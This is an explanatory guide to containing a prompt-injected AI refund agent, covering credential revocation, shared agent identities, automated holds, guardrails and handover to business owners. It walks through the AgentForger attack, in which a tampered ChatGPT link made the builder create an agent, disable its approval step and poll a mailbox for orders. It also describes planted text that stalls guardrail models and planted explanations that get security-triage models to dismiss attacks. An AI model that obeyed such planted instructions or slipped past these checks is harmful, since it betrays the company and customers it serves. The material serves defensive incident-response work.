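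Knight had limits that might have helped, but they weren't connected to the system that sent the orders. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. Knight's monitoring screen didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. Another control blocked orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market, but it let through errors within that range and didn't cover the 212 orders. According to the SEC, Knight lacked a control that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it. For the retailer, the equivalent is to compare the total refunded on each order with what the customer paid.

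Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

Knight's technology staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The fault lost the firm an average of roughly $10 million a minute, so even a few minutes of diagnosis cost more than almost any interruption would have. The retailer's affected line loses $1.50 a minute, so its team can spend an hour finding the right page, provided a cap limits the damage if the hijack turns out to be larger.

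### How revoking credentials works, and how it fails

The team may also need to revoke the agent's credentials, for example if the agent could have sent them to someone. Many services use OAuth, in which an agent presents an access token with each request and, when that token expires, uses a refresh token to get another.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard way to revoke access tokens and refresh tokens. It requires identity systems to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. Revoking only an access token may achieve little, because the system doesn't have to revoke the matching refresh token, which the agent can use to get a new access token.

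Whether a cancelled access token stops working at once depends on how services check it. If the token is only a reference number, the service checks it with the identity system on every request, so the cancellation takes effect at the next one. But many tokens are self-contained, carrying their own permissions and expiry time, protected by a digital signature. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that services check tokens from Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system, locally and normally don't contact Entra again. A cancelled token can therefore keep working until it expires.

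With Microsoft, that takes an hour by default. An hour's delay costs the retailer $90 in the affected line, or $9,000 if the hijack has spread everywhere. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes but found that they made applications less reliable without removing the risk.

Its alternative is continuous access evaluation, in which Entra notifies participating services of events such as a disabled account or a revoked session. Services should react almost immediately, though Microsoft allows for a delay of up to 15 minutes. Tokens in these sessions can last up to 28 hours because services no longer rely on expiry to end access. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. They are safe only where the service receives the notices and acts on them. Microsoft began with its own email, chat and file services,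 so the retailer should find out whether its refund system supports continuous access evaluation.

Changing an agent's permissions can be slower still. Services keep copies of access rules and group memberships, and Microsoft warns that these copies may take up to a day to update. If the agent works through an ordinary user account, removing that account from the group allowed to issue refunds might have no effect until the next day. For urgent changes, Microsoft advises administrators to revoke the user's sessions as well.

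The identity system can also report success while the dangerous token still works. Under the OAuth standard, it sends the same success code whether it has cancelled a valid token or received one that was already invalid, so a responder who submits the wrong string might not notice the mistake. Testing the credential that was meant to be cancelled, as Cline now does, would catch this.

One agent may also hold several sets of tokens. According to */oauth2/token/revoke*, a documentation page for Ping Identity's system, revoking a refresh token cancels all the tokens from the same authorisation. Tokens from separate authorisations must be revoked separately. If staff connected the refund agent to the payment system in January and to email in March, they may have to revoke both sets. Stolen tokens can also keep working after a company switches off the software they belonged to, as the Salesloft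 Drift theft showed.

### When agents share credentials

Shared credentials make it harder to stop only the hijacked agents. In Microsoft's system, each agent has its own identity but relies on the credentials of a blueprint, a template from which a company can create many agents. A blueprint can have as many as 250 agent identities under one common type of permission. Replacing the blueprint's credentials may therefore interrupt the retailer's refund agent, its purchasing agent and many others at the same time.

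Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes how an administrator can disable one agent, disable a blueprint and so every agent created from it, or block all agents in the company's tenant. Disabling one agent is better if only that agent is affected. But if an attacker has the blueprint's credentials, the other agents created from it are exposed too.

Despite its name, the widest option has gaps. Agents that sign in through user accounts need a separate blocking policy. Agents built with earlier Microsoft tools may be registered as ordinary applications, so a block on agent identities would miss them. The policies also work by refusing new tokens, so tokens already issued may remain usable for a while.

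Microsoft recommends trying these policies in report-only mode, which shows what they would block without blocking anything. Doing this during an attack would waste time, so the retailer should run the test in advance to find out which agents a company-wide block would stop.

When an agent comes from another company's blueprint, that company manages the agent's credentials, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026). The customer can disable the agent in its own systems but can't replace a stolen credential, so it should arrange an emergency contact at the supplier in advance.

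### Scheduled runs, queued jobs and AgentForger

Stopping the agent the team can see isn't enough if something will restart it. The security firm Zenity demonstrated this with AgentForger, an attack on OpenAI's Workspace Agents, which companies use to automate work across email, chat and shared files. The attack became public in July 2026.

Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* describes a link to ChatGPT's own website that contained an attacker's instructions. If a logged-in employee clicked it, the site's agent builder followed the instructions without asking for confirmation. It created a new agent under the employee's account, gave it the account's existing connections and switched off the approval normally required before it sent email. The attack worked only if the employee had access to Workspace Agents and had already connected at least one service, such as Outlook.

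It also set up staggered hourly schedules, so the agent ran every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Each time, the agent checked the employee's mailbox for orders from the attacker, carried them out and emailed back the results. The employee didn't have to do anything after the first click.

In Zenity Labs' own tests, described in *AgentForger Part 2*, a forged agent found passwords in Slack messages and a file with every employee's pay, and sent colleagues a link to a fake login page. OpenAI fixed the flaw four days after Zenity reported it. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* says OpenAI removed the part of the ChatGPT link that carried the instructions. That prevented new forged agents, but it would not by itself have switched off one that already existed.

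A security team facing such an agent would need to disable it, delete all 12 of its schedules, end its connections and look for other agents under the same account. The team would also have to change every password the agent had found, along with any that colleagues had entered on the fake page. Closing the builder page would have no effect, and deleting only one schedule would leave 11 in place. Blocking the attacker's address would cut off new orders but leave the agent and its access in place.

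OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business* explains that other software, including a company's own scheduled jobs, can start an agent. The team therefore has to disable these outside triggers as well as the agent's schedules.

Responders should also allow for log delays before deciding that the agent has stopped. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, 99% of events reach the logs within 30 minutes. An agent on a five-minute schedule could run six times in that period, so an empty log ten minutes after a shutdown is weak evidence that the shutdown worked.

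In AgentForger, the attacker's instructions could turn off human approval because it was one of the settings the builder filled in. Human approval protects a retailer only if neither the agent nor anything that creates agents can change that setting.

Jobs the agent has already queued may still run after it is stopped. Suppose the retailer's agent approves refunds throughout the day and the payment system sends them at midnight. If the team stops the agent at 6 p.m., about 27 bad refunds worth $1,620 are already in the queue. The payment system will send them with its own credentials unless someone holds them. Some systems also retry failed requests, so refunds that failed during the shutdown might go through as soon as access returns.

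### Copying evidence without leaving the hijack running

CoSAI recommends taking forensic copies before containment, including copies of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the state of the database the system searches for documents. Copying first makes sense because resetting an agent's memory or deleting its conversations can destroy the only record of what it read. CoSAI also calls for a record of every containment action.

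But copying takes time. In the affected line, an hour of copying costs $90, which is cheap if the evidence helps the team find other poisoned pages. At Knight, the whole disaster lasted less than an hour. In OpenAI's case, agents went on reading secrets for hours between the alert and the response. Always copying first would sometimes cause far more damage than losing the evidence would.

The team can mostly avoid this conflict by separating steps that stop harm from steps that delete things. Holding refunds at the tool and disabling an agent's identity destroy nothing, and both can take effect within minutes. Microsoft recommends disabling for investigations because it leaves all the records in place. Deleting a blueprint also removes its agents, and nobody can restore them after 30 days. Once the harm has stopped, the team can make its copies, and leave resets and deletions until last.

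CoSAI's own implementation advice is likewise to contain an incident without destroying evidence. This is a better rule for agents than copying everything first.

Stopping an agent destroys some evidence, such as the text it is working on at that moment. If the platform can pause a session, the team should pause it instead of ending it. If it can't, and the agent is still sending out customer data, the team should end the session and accept losing that evidence. The retailer probably rents its model from a developer and can't copy the weights anyway.

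A stop can also take time to reverse. The Isle of Man guidance says containment should be reversible, and disabling an account meets that requirement. But Microsoft warns that its email service can take 35 to 40 minutes to recognise a user account after an administrator re-enables it. The retailer receives more than 500 refund requests in that time.

### A workable order for the retailer

The retailer's refund tool can enforce a cap, and the loss in the affected line is slow. In that situation, the team could proceed as follows:

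1. Hold generous refunds in every product line, including those already in the payment queue. This limits the loss before anyone knows the cause.
2. Save the suspect page exactly as the agent received it, then block the page and its stored copies for every agent. Give the refund agent the last clean version.
3. Block the refund agent from sending email, changing addresses or saving notes, until someone has checked what it did with those tools in the affected runs.
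4. Let the agent keep deciding requests in the affected line for two hours, but have a person approve every payment there.
5. Revoke credentials if the agent exposed them or used them where it had no reason to.
6. Copy the affected sessions and memory before resetting anything.

The two hours in step 4 test whether the block worked, which would be impossible if the team had stopped the agent at the start. If the hijack were still active, the line would produce a generous decision every 36 minutes on average, and the chance of seeing none in two hours would be about 4%. Two hours without one is therefore good evidence that the team has found the right page. If generous decisions keep coming, the team should hand the whole line to people and look for another cause.

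The order changes if credentials have already leaked outside the company. Revoking them then comes first, because an attacker can use them without the agent, and a refund cap won't prevent that.

A full stop is the right choice if the retailer can't enforce a cap, if the agent is sending data out through a route nobody can close, or if a hostile note has entered memory that the agent loads for every request. In the last case, the team might avoid a full stop by loading a clean copy of the memory from before the page changed. Any other agents that use the same memory must also load the clean copy or stop. The company should decide beforehand who may order a full stop, so that nobody has to look for that person while refunds are still going out.

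## How much of the response can be automated?

The alarm on the affected product line may go off at 1 a.m., when nobody is at work. If nobody sees it until 8 a.m., the hijack costs the retailer another $630, or $63,000 if it has spread to every line. Software could act within seconds, but it could also act on a false alarm. And if the software can stop the agent, anyone who can set off the alarm can too.

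### Speed against false stops

In ETN's Finnish news report *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, the security company Check Point argues that software must stop a hijacked agent immediately because people can't react as fast as the agent acts. The delay between OpenAI's July alert and its response supports this argument.

Check Point also warns that people find ways around controls that interrupt their work too readily. For agents that break rules while pursuing their proper task, it prefers "steering". Steering software compares each planned action with the original task, blocks dangerous actions and suggests a safe alternative. In Check Point's own laboratory tests, steering blocked attacks about as well as simple blocking did, and agents finished nearly as many tasks as they did without controls. But steering might well miss the retailer's hijack, because the customer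 asked for a refund.

*SecODD* (2026) gives an invented example of a false stop. A defence agent sees software renaming many files on an important server, mistakes this for ransomware and cuts the server off, which disrupts a service that customers use. The renaming was part of an approved migration, but the agent had no record of it. *SecODD* proposes requiring two independent signs of ransomware, withdrawing the agent's authority to act automatically when it lacks current information about approved changes, and suspending that authority after repeated false alarms. For the retailer, the equivalent of information about approved changes is the register of promotions and policy changes.

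The cost of a false alarm depends on what the software does next. If requests arrive evenly and a person takes over at 8 a.m., the retailer's options compare as follows:

| Automatic response at 1 a.m. | Cost if the alarm is false | Bad refunds prevented, hijack in one line | Bad refunds prevented, hijack everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold generous refunds in the affected line | $5 | $630 | $630 |
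| Hold generous refunds in every line | $470 | $630 | $63,000 |
| Stop the agent | $23,300 | $630 | $63,000 |

The retailer's alarms go off falsely about once every 130 days, so an automatic hold in every line is inexpensive protection against bad refunds. An automatic full stop prevents no more bad refunds than the hold and costs 50 times as much when the alarm is false.

### Limits outside the model

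The simplest automatic controls are fixed limits that ordinary software enforces. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a gateway that every model call and tool call must pass through. The gateway sets separate limits on the amount of text processed, the number of calls, the running time and the size of tool results.

*Persistent Billable State* (2026) gives examples of such settings. The strictest allows two tool calls per turn and 10 in total, and cuts the agent off once model fees pass 5 cents. The loosest allows five per turn and 30 in total, with a 50-cent cut-off. These limits protect a company from attackers who run up its AI bill. The hijacked refund agent could stay within them because only its payments are unusual.

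The retailer therefore needs a limit on the money paid above policy, checked before each payment. *Token Budgets* (2026), a study of 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, compares three kinds of control. Software that only counts calls can't enforce a limit in dollars. Software that adds up the cost after each call still lets through the call that breaks the limit, while a check before the call can refuse it. For model fees, that check has to rely on an estimate, and one crude estimator let spending exceed the cap by 53% with one provider and 68% with another. Refunds are easier to check because the amount is known before the tool pays.

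Even an advance check can fail when many runs happen at once. Suppose $100 remains under the cap and two runs each propose a refund $60 above policy. If the tool checks both before paying either, both pass and the total goes $20 over. *Agent libOS* (2026) avoids this by reserving the budget before an action goes out. Applied to refunds, the rule is:

paid + reserved + new amount ≤ cap

The first run reserves $60, which leaves only $40, so the second has to wait. If the payment system doesn't reply, the tool should keep the full amount reserved until someone finds out whether the money was sent.

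The affected line normally pays 4 × $60 = $240 a day above policy. A daily cap of $840 would allow 14 generous refunds, the same number that sets off the alarm. The hijack would then cost roughly $750 a day instead of $2,160, even if nobody responded for weeks. The retailer also needs a company-wide cap in case every line is hijacked. A cap of $27,000, compared with a normal daily total of $24,000, would cut off such a hijack in less than three hours, but a hijack in one line would not trigger it.

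Rate-based cut-offs react to how fast something happens. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports advice to route agents through a gateway that monitors for spikes in call rates and unusually large data pulls. That would help if the agent started copying customer records in bulk. For refunds, the retailer should instead measure the rate of generous decisions.

A company also has to check that its cut-off works. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a stand-down drill, in which staff tell agents to stop and then check that the agents have lost their access and are doing nothing. It advises running the drill on agents working together, as they would in actual use.

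### Stops that an attacker sets off on purpose

A competitor or a blackmailer might set off an alarm just to stop the agent. About ten extra generous refunds in a day would trigger the affected line's alarm, and an attacker could try to get them with a batch of slightly late returns and a plausible excuse. If the alarm stopped the whole agent, the retailer would lose about $23,300 overnight, and the attacker would also receive the refunds. If it only held generous refunds, the attack would cost the retailer about $470 in reviews. Repeated false alarms might also lead staff to switch the automation off, which would help an attacker planning a real theft.

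Attackers can also target the software that checks the agent. Many companies use a second language model as a guardrail to judge whether an action is safe. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes planted text that imitates the format of the guardrail's own analysis and makes it reason at great length. The guardrail processed 13 to 63 times as much text in isolated tests, and delays in complete systems grew by up to 148 times. With the longest delay, a one-second check would take about two and a half minutes. When several agents share a guardrail, one document containing such text can delay them all.

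The company then has to decide what happens when the guardrail doesn't respond. The attacker has bypassed the guardrail if actions go through unchecked, or shut down the business if everything stops.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which is voluntary US guidance, tends to favour shutdown. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guidance calls for shutdown policies to cover monitor outages and tampering. It is mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, where a pause delays research. It also defines a control incident as something neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do, which excludes prompt injection. If a retailer shut down whenever its monitor failed, attackers could easily halt its operations by disabling the monitor. Its refund tool could instead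 keep paying refunds within policy and hold the rest, without using a language model.

### CoSAI's prompt-injection playbook

A playbook is a prepared procedure for one kind of incident. CoSAI includes samples written for CACAO, an OASIS format that lets security software read a playbook and carry out its steps. A step can run a script, give a person a task, start another playbook or choose between branches. The sample for prompt injection works as follows:

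1. Software scans user input, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack templates. If it finds none, the playbook ends.
2. If it finds one in user input, it suspends the session and asks a person to review the conversation.
3. If it finds one in retrieved content, it applies stricter checks, lowers the document's ranking or removes the content.
4. If it finds one in the agent's configuration, it takes the agent offline and starts a security review.
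5. In all three cases, it sends an alert and the trace to the security operations centre, logs the incident and ends.

The steps deal with the hostile text but not with what the agent did after reading it. They don't include reversing the agent's actions, finding other runs that read the same page, or notifying the business owner. CoSAI's own playbook outline includes recovery procedures and a communication plan, but the sample has neither. CoSAI's separate playbook for poisoned memory is better because it includes a step for deleting or relabelling the bad entries.

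The retailer's hijack might never trigger this playbook, because a scan for known templates can miss new wording or a plain false statement. Only the scan can start the playbook, so the alarm on generous refunds can't. If the scan did recognise the text, the playbook could remove it and alert the security team, but it wouldn't tell the head of refunds about the money already paid.

The branch for retrieved content is also the easiest to abuse. An attacker who types a well-known injection into a chat loses only that chat, but one who posts it in reviews on hundreds of product pages could make the software withhold those pages, including the return terms the agent needs. The software should remove only the suspect review where it can.

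A company can't run the sample playbook as written, because its steps contain descriptions but no commands, and it uses a "decision" step and an "incident-response" type that are missing from CoSAI's own lists of what CACAO supports. While rewriting it, the retailer could let the refund alarm start the procedure, which would then hold generous refunds and copy the evidence at the same time. It could also add a message to the head of refunds and a list of payments to review.

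### AIR: an agent that repairs its own incidents

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, give the agent itself much more of the response. AIR, short for Agent Incident Response, uses rules with three parts, all of which a developer can write largely in ordinary language:

- **Trigger:** the tool whose use activates the rule, such as the tool that runs Python code.
- **Check:** the condition that counts as an incident, such as a sensitive file copied into an unprotected folder.
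- **Remedy:** what to do about it, such as deleting the copy and confirming that no other sensitive files are exposed.

After each tool call, AIR selects the rules for that tool. The agent then judges whether any rule's condition holds, using the latest result, part of the recent context and what it can find out about the current state of its environment. If a condition holds, the agent carries out the remedy with its own tools and abandons the task; otherwise it continues.

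AIR then gives the agent the details of the incident and has it write a new blocking rule. After the copied-file incident, for example, the rule blocks any plan to copy files from system folders into users' folders. From then on, AIR checks each plan against the blocking rules before the agent calls a tool.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with agents that ran on GPT-5 and did three kinds of work: writing code, doing simulated household chores and using a web browser. People wrote the rules and judged the results by hand. Adding up the results for each category of risk gives these totals:

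| Measure | Code | Household | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky tasks | 750 | 250 | 210 |
| Tasks that led to an incident | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Incidents detected | 542 (95.6%) | 143 (100%) | 44 (93.6%) |
| Incidents repaired | 122 of 122 in repairable categories | 134 (93.7%) | 43 (91.5%) |
| Incidents the new rule would prevent | 535 (94.4%) | 138 (96.5%) | 43 (91.5%) |
| Average time for a check | 6.9 seconds | 8.6 seconds | 11.7 seconds |
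| Average time for a repair | 10.5 seconds | 22.2 seconds | 25.9 seconds |
| Run time on safe tasks | Not reported | 1.44 times as long | 1.40 times as long |

The household agent did not reach the repair rate of above 95% claimed in the paper's introduction. But the agents usually detected and repaired an incident in less than 40 seconds, far faster than a person could.

Written remedies raised the success rate substantially. When Xiao and colleagues removed them and left the agent to work out a repair, the rate fell from 92% to 81% for household tasks and from 98% to 77% for computer use. The 98% is higher than the figure in the table because it counts only detected incidents.

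The blocking rules also worked well when the same tasks came up again. In a sample of 100 code tasks, incidents fell from 54 in the first round to 6 in the second and none in the third. However, the experiment didn't count the legitimate plans that the new rules blocked, so it can't show whether the rules were too broad.

Results were weaker when GPT-5 wrote the incident rules. Detection fell to 84.6% for code and 88.6% for computer use, though it was still 96.0% for household tasks. The agents repaired 88.8% of the detected household incidents and 84.6% of those in computer use, or about 85% and 75% of all incidents in those two settings. Some rules were too narrow, such as one that covered a metal fork in a microwave but might miss other dangerous objects. Others required impossible actions, such as restoring a deleted file. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people need to check such rules.

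### What the AIR tests leave open

Most of the incidents came from risky tasks, such as an instruction to put a fork in a microwave, and nobody was trying to prevent the repair. The computer-use tests included phishing and text meant to mislead the agent, which are closer to a hijack. The agent detected 11 of 12 incidents involving such text and repaired 10. But these attacks came from an existing benchmark, so their designers weren't trying to defeat AIR.

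An attacker who knew about AIR could target the check, because the agent judges its own conduct, possibly with the hostile text still in its context. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the agent report its confidence and pass doubtful cases to a person, but a deceived agent may still be confident.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. In a simulated company network, language models that sorted security alerts removed 90% of the false alarms but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks they saw. Attackers could get more attacks dismissed by planting innocent explanations in the data. The results improved when fixed rules first decided what the model was allowed to dismiss. The most serious alerts then went straight to people, and the model could close others only when it was at least 90% confident. With these rules, the model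 dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it across three simulated networks, but it dismissed four attacks in three new networks.

Repair is also impossible for many incidents. In 18 of the 25 code categories, which produced 445 of the 567 incidents, the agent could restore nothing, for example after it had posted a sensitive file online. AIR acts after the tool call, so a refund may already have left the retailer's account, whereas a limit in the refund tool can hold the payment before it leaves. AIR's checks would be more useful for actions that a program can't easily assess, such as an email that gives away a customer's details.

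Automatic remedies can also destroy evidence. AIR's example rule for phishing has the agent delete the suspicious email from the inbox, although investigators may need the email to find who else received it. An attacker could also exploit the new blocking rules by staging an incident in the hope that the agent writes a rule against legitimate refunds. Those refunds would then stay blocked until somebody found the rule.

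AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe household and computer-use tasks, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5% (at 95% confidence). If refund requests were comparable, that would mean up to 700 false alarms a day. At $4 each, reviewing them would cost $2,800, more than the hijack does. The agents completed only 53 of the 85 tasks, so some may have failed before reaching a step that could have set off a false alarm. Counting only the completed tasks raises the upper limit to about 5.5%, or 1,100 false alarms a day. Xiao and colleagues reported no safe-task test for the code agent.

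There seems to be no independent test of AIR yet, so the evidence for it comes entirely from the people who built it.

### Decisions that still need a person

Investigation is harder to automate than a payment hold. *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 language models copies of the disks from ten compromised cloud computers, along with the security alerts. The models reliably found the problems the alerts pointed to, but they struggled to find intrusions that had raised no alert. None found and fixed every problem on even one computer. A retailer that let an agent decide when the search was complete would probably stop too early.

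Some repairs are unsafe to automate because nobody knows what they would break. *BlueSTAR* (2026) gives the example of a company network's main administrator account, whose password may be saved in services and scheduled tasks across the network. No method can reliably list all of these before a password reset takes effect. Software can block the account, but the block does more harm the longer it lasts, and lifting it too early lets the attacker back in.

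For the retailer, software can safely hold generous refunds, copy the evidence and call someone. A person should decide whether to release the hold, revoke credentials that other agents share or stop the agent completely. CoSAI makes the incident commander, who has authority over the whole response, accountable for taking a model offline, yet its sample playbook disables an agent without human approval. If the retailer wants software to disable an agent at 1 a.m., the incident commander should approve the exact conditions in advance.

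## When does security hand over to the business, and what is handed over?

Holding generous refunds stops the retailer's losses but creates a queue. About 17 refunds join it every hour, nearly all for customers whom the agent would normally have paid. The head of refunds is the business owner here, meaning the person answerable for the process the agent carries out, and so has to decide whether to pay these customers, what to tell them and how long they can wait.

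### Who decides what

| Decision | Who decides | Where the facts come from |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attacker still have control? | Security lead | Traces, page histories and tests of credentials |
| Should the agent or one of its tools stop? | Incident commander | Security for the risk, the head of refunds for the cost |
| Should the company pay a held refund, and how long can customers wait? | Head of refunds | Order records and the refund policy |
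| Does the law require a notice? | Legal staff | Security for the data involved, the head of refunds for customers and losses |

These decisions need different evidence. Security can confirm that the agent no longer reads the poisoned page, but that doesn't show whether a particular customer deserved a refund. The head of refunds may see generous refunds fall back to 2% and conclude that the attack is over, even though the agent is still emailing customers' details to an outsider.

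Deciding whether to stop the agent requires knowledge from both security and the refunds department. Only the refunds department knows what manual decisions cost and how many trained people are available. But it is held responsible for slow refunds, so its head has a reason to keep the agent running. While security believes the attacker may still have control, the incident commander should make the final decision. The head of refunds should be able to demand a stop at any time, and turning the agent back on needs separate approval.

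Meghnagi and colleagues list at least four owners of an AI incident: the security operations centre, the team that runs the AI platform, the application owner, and the privacy or legal office. They warn that nobody responds if a company hasn't settled these owners' roles in advance. But "application owner" could mean the manager who maintains the refund agent's software, who has no authority to give away the company's money. The retailer should therefore name a person and a deputy for each role.

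### CoSAI's tables leave out the business owner

CoSAI provides an example table of responsibilities. It shows who is responsible (does the work), accountable (has final authority), consulted (gives advice beforehand) and informed (learns of the decision).

| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
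| Take a model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| Speak outside the company | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |

The table has no column for the business owner or for security analysts. If the retailer copied it, nobody would have to tell the head of refunds about the incident or ask them about a full stop. The technical investigation would fall to AI engineers, who may not know how to trace an attacker.

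This is probably an oversight. CoSAI tells companies to adapt the table, includes business stakeholders in the response team and advises weighing the business impact of containment. But it doesn't assign those stakeholders any decisions.

A second table in the same framework makes product managers accountable for severity, impact and priority, but only in playbooks, so it doesn't supply the missing authority. A playbook in the CACAO format can carry fixed scores for all three, and CoSAI's sample for poisoned training data has a severity of 75 and an impact of 60. A product manager sets these scores before an incident, so they can help software sort alarms but can't reflect how many customers are waiting during one.

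For a live incident, Meghnagi and colleagues point to a method from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. It rates five kinds of impact from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) and uses the highest rating as the overall severity. The retailer's head of refunds could rate the financial loss at 1 and its security team could rate the exposure of customers' data at 3, making the overall severity 3. Using the highest rating prevents a small loss from hiding a serious leak, but it also means that one cautious guess can raise the severity of the whole incident.

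The NIST guidance by Nelson and colleagues is clearer about the business side and gives business process owners a role in incident response. These owners may have useful views on what to restore first, and responders should keep them up to date. Senior leaders may have authority over drastic steps, such as shutting down a critical service. Under the guidance, business owners only advise, but each organisation's policy should set out who may disconnect or shut down technology. The retailer could use that policy to give the head of refunds authority over held refunds.

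Financial firms in the EU have less freedom because the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires them to assign roles for different kinds of incident and to report major ones to senior management. To decide whether an incident is major, a firm has to consider how many clients it affected, how long it lasted and what it cost, among other things. A bank's security team would need much of this information from the business within hours, so it couldn't wait until the investigation was over to involve the business.

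### One handover, or two teams at once?

A company can let security finish containment and then hand everything to the business in one step. The main advantage is that the business receives a stable list, since early lists change. Suppose the retailer's team finds one poisoned page and then another two days later. If the refunds department has already told customers that only one product line was affected, it has to correct itself, much as Salesloft did when the Drift theft turned out to include email tokens.

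Business staff can also accidentally damage an investigation. A product manager who sees the hidden text may delete it before anyone copies it. A refunds clerk may phone a customer who turns out to be an accomplice. If an employee's account was used to edit the page, someone in the business unit may be a suspect. Nelson and colleagues warn that incident records can identify people who may have acted improperly, and advise restricting access to the records.

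Security and the business can instead work in parallel under one incident commander. Security looks for the cause while the refunds department deals with the queue. If the retailer waited three days for a complete log search before involving the department, about 1,200 refunds would build up. At 100 decisions a day, one person would need 12 working days to clear them. If the head of refunds assigned four people on the first morning, they could keep up with the 400 generous refunds that arrive on a normal day.

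Working in parallel causes its own problems. Both teams want the same engineers, and requests for news interrupt the investigators. The two teams may also give conflicting orders, such as one to restore the product page and another to keep it blocked. A single commander can settle such conflicts, but only with current information from both teams. Nelson and colleagues recommend procedures that set out what to report, to whom and at what times. An update every two hours would let the head of refunds plan and let the investigators work uninterrupted in between.

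Parallel work is better whenever containment affects customers, because they start waiting as soon as the hold begins. A single handover is enough for a small incident, such as a blocked chat in which the agent paid nothing. A single handover may also be safer when a manager in the affected department is a suspect. The commander can then ask another manager to handle the queue.

In the retailer's case, responsibility should therefore move one decision at a time. The head of refunds takes over the held refunds as soon as the hold begins, and takes over the payments already made when the list is reliable enough to act on. Security remains responsible for deciding whether the attacker still has control until it has removed the cause.

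### What the handover record contains

Suppose the attacker edits the product page at 9 a.m. on a Friday. The affected line reaches its limit of 14 generous refunds at about 5:30 p.m. But the alarm has a low priority, nobody is on call and the retailer hasn't yet automated the hold. At 9 a.m. on Monday a responder sees the alarm, holds generous refunds in every line and phones the head of refunds. The team blocks the page at 10 a.m. By noon it has seen no generous decisions in the affected line for two hours, and it sends this record:

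| Field | Entry at noon on Monday, version 1 |
|---|---|
| Affected subset | Refund requests for one product line |
| Confidence | High that the page caused the rise in refunds; low that nothing else is affected |
| Time window | Friday 9 a.m., when the page changed, to Monday 10 a.m., when the team blocked it |
| Transaction list | 608 requests that read the page. Before the hold, the agent paid 120 generous refunds, $7,200 above policy in total. The hijack caused about 108 of them ($6,480), but nobody knows which |
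| Disabled | Payment of generous refunds in every line; the page and its copies; the refund agent's ability to send email, change addresses or save notes |
| Still running | The agent's decisions in every line; payments within policy, with a person approving each one in the affected line; the purchasing agent |
| Evidence holds | The page and its history, all 608 traces and a copy of the agent's memory. Nobody may edit the page or the customers' records without asking security |
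| Open questions | Who changed the page? Did any run send out data or save a note? Did the purchasing agent act on the page? |
| Next decisions | Head of refunds: what to do with 51 held refunds, by 2 p.m. Security lead: whether the attacker still has access, by 4 p.m. Legal: whether a notice is due, by 5 p.m. |

The handover needs separate entries for the affected subset and the confidence in it. The two clean hours are good evidence that the team blocked the right page, but they don't show whether an earlier run leaked an address. A single "high confidence" rating for the whole incident would hide that difference, and the head of refunds might wrongly reassure customers that their data was safe.

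The transaction list should give the order number, amount paid, amount due under policy and trace identifier for every request, including those with normal refunds. The refunds department couldn't identify which payments to examine from the $6,480 total alone. What it can do with the list will depend on the law on reversing payments.

People often leave out what is still running, as OpenAI did with one version of its model. The purchasing agent is the important entry in the retailer's record. It can no longer read the page, but it may already have ordered goods because of what it read, and the agent's manager needs to know that.

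Nelson and colleagues recommend tracking the state and expected completion time of every action, and the next steps. They also distinguish an emergency workaround that must end within hours from a temporary one that can last two weeks. The retailer should set an expiry time whenever it disables something. Otherwise the block on address changes may stay in place for months because each team assumes the other still needs it.

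Each new version of the record should replace the last and mark what has changed. If the team finds a second poisoned page on Wednesday, the refunds department needs to see which orders have been added. The record should also refer to the attacker's text by file name instead of quoting it, because a manager might ask an AI assistant to summarise the record, and the assistant could then read the injection.

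### When finance or customer support notices first

The warning may also come from the business. An accountant may see that refunds in one product line have risen tenfold, or a support worker may hear from a customer whose refund was larger than expected. CoSAI lists staff reports and user complaints among the ways to learn of an AI incident. Nelson and colleagues recommend giving outsiders a way to report possible incidents and considering those reports carefully.

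An accountant who sees too many refunds has no reason to suspect a web page. The refunds look like the result of a pricing mistake, a faulty product or dishonest customers, so the accountant may report them to the product team. That team might tidy up the page and remove the evidence. It might also ask the agent's developers to make the agent stricter, which could reduce refunds without removing the hidden text. OpenAI tended to treat misalignment largely as a research question, which carried a similar risk.

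Finance needs one number to call and a short list of details to provide: a few order numbers, the normal and current rates, and when the change began. Until security replies, staff shouldn't edit the page, contact the customers or test requests on the live agent. Security should assign the report a named owner within an hour so that departments don't pass it around for days.

Finance could also have the power to start a hold without waiting for security. On a normal day, holding generous refunds in one product line means 4 reviews at $4 each, or $16. During the hijack, it means 40 reviews for $160 and saves $2,160. With p as the chance that a hijack is under way, the expected daily costs are:

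- hold = (1 − p) × $16 + p × $160
- no hold = p × $2,160

The two are equal when p is about 0.8%. An accountant who has seen refunds rise tenfold has good reason to put p far higher. Releasing the hold should still require security's agreement, because a convincing innocent explanation could come from the attacker.

### When the company has to notify someone

A legal deadline can start during the investigation, so legal staff need the first version of the record and the times at which the company learned each important fact. Under some laws the deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of an incident, and under others from when it formally decides how serious the incident is.

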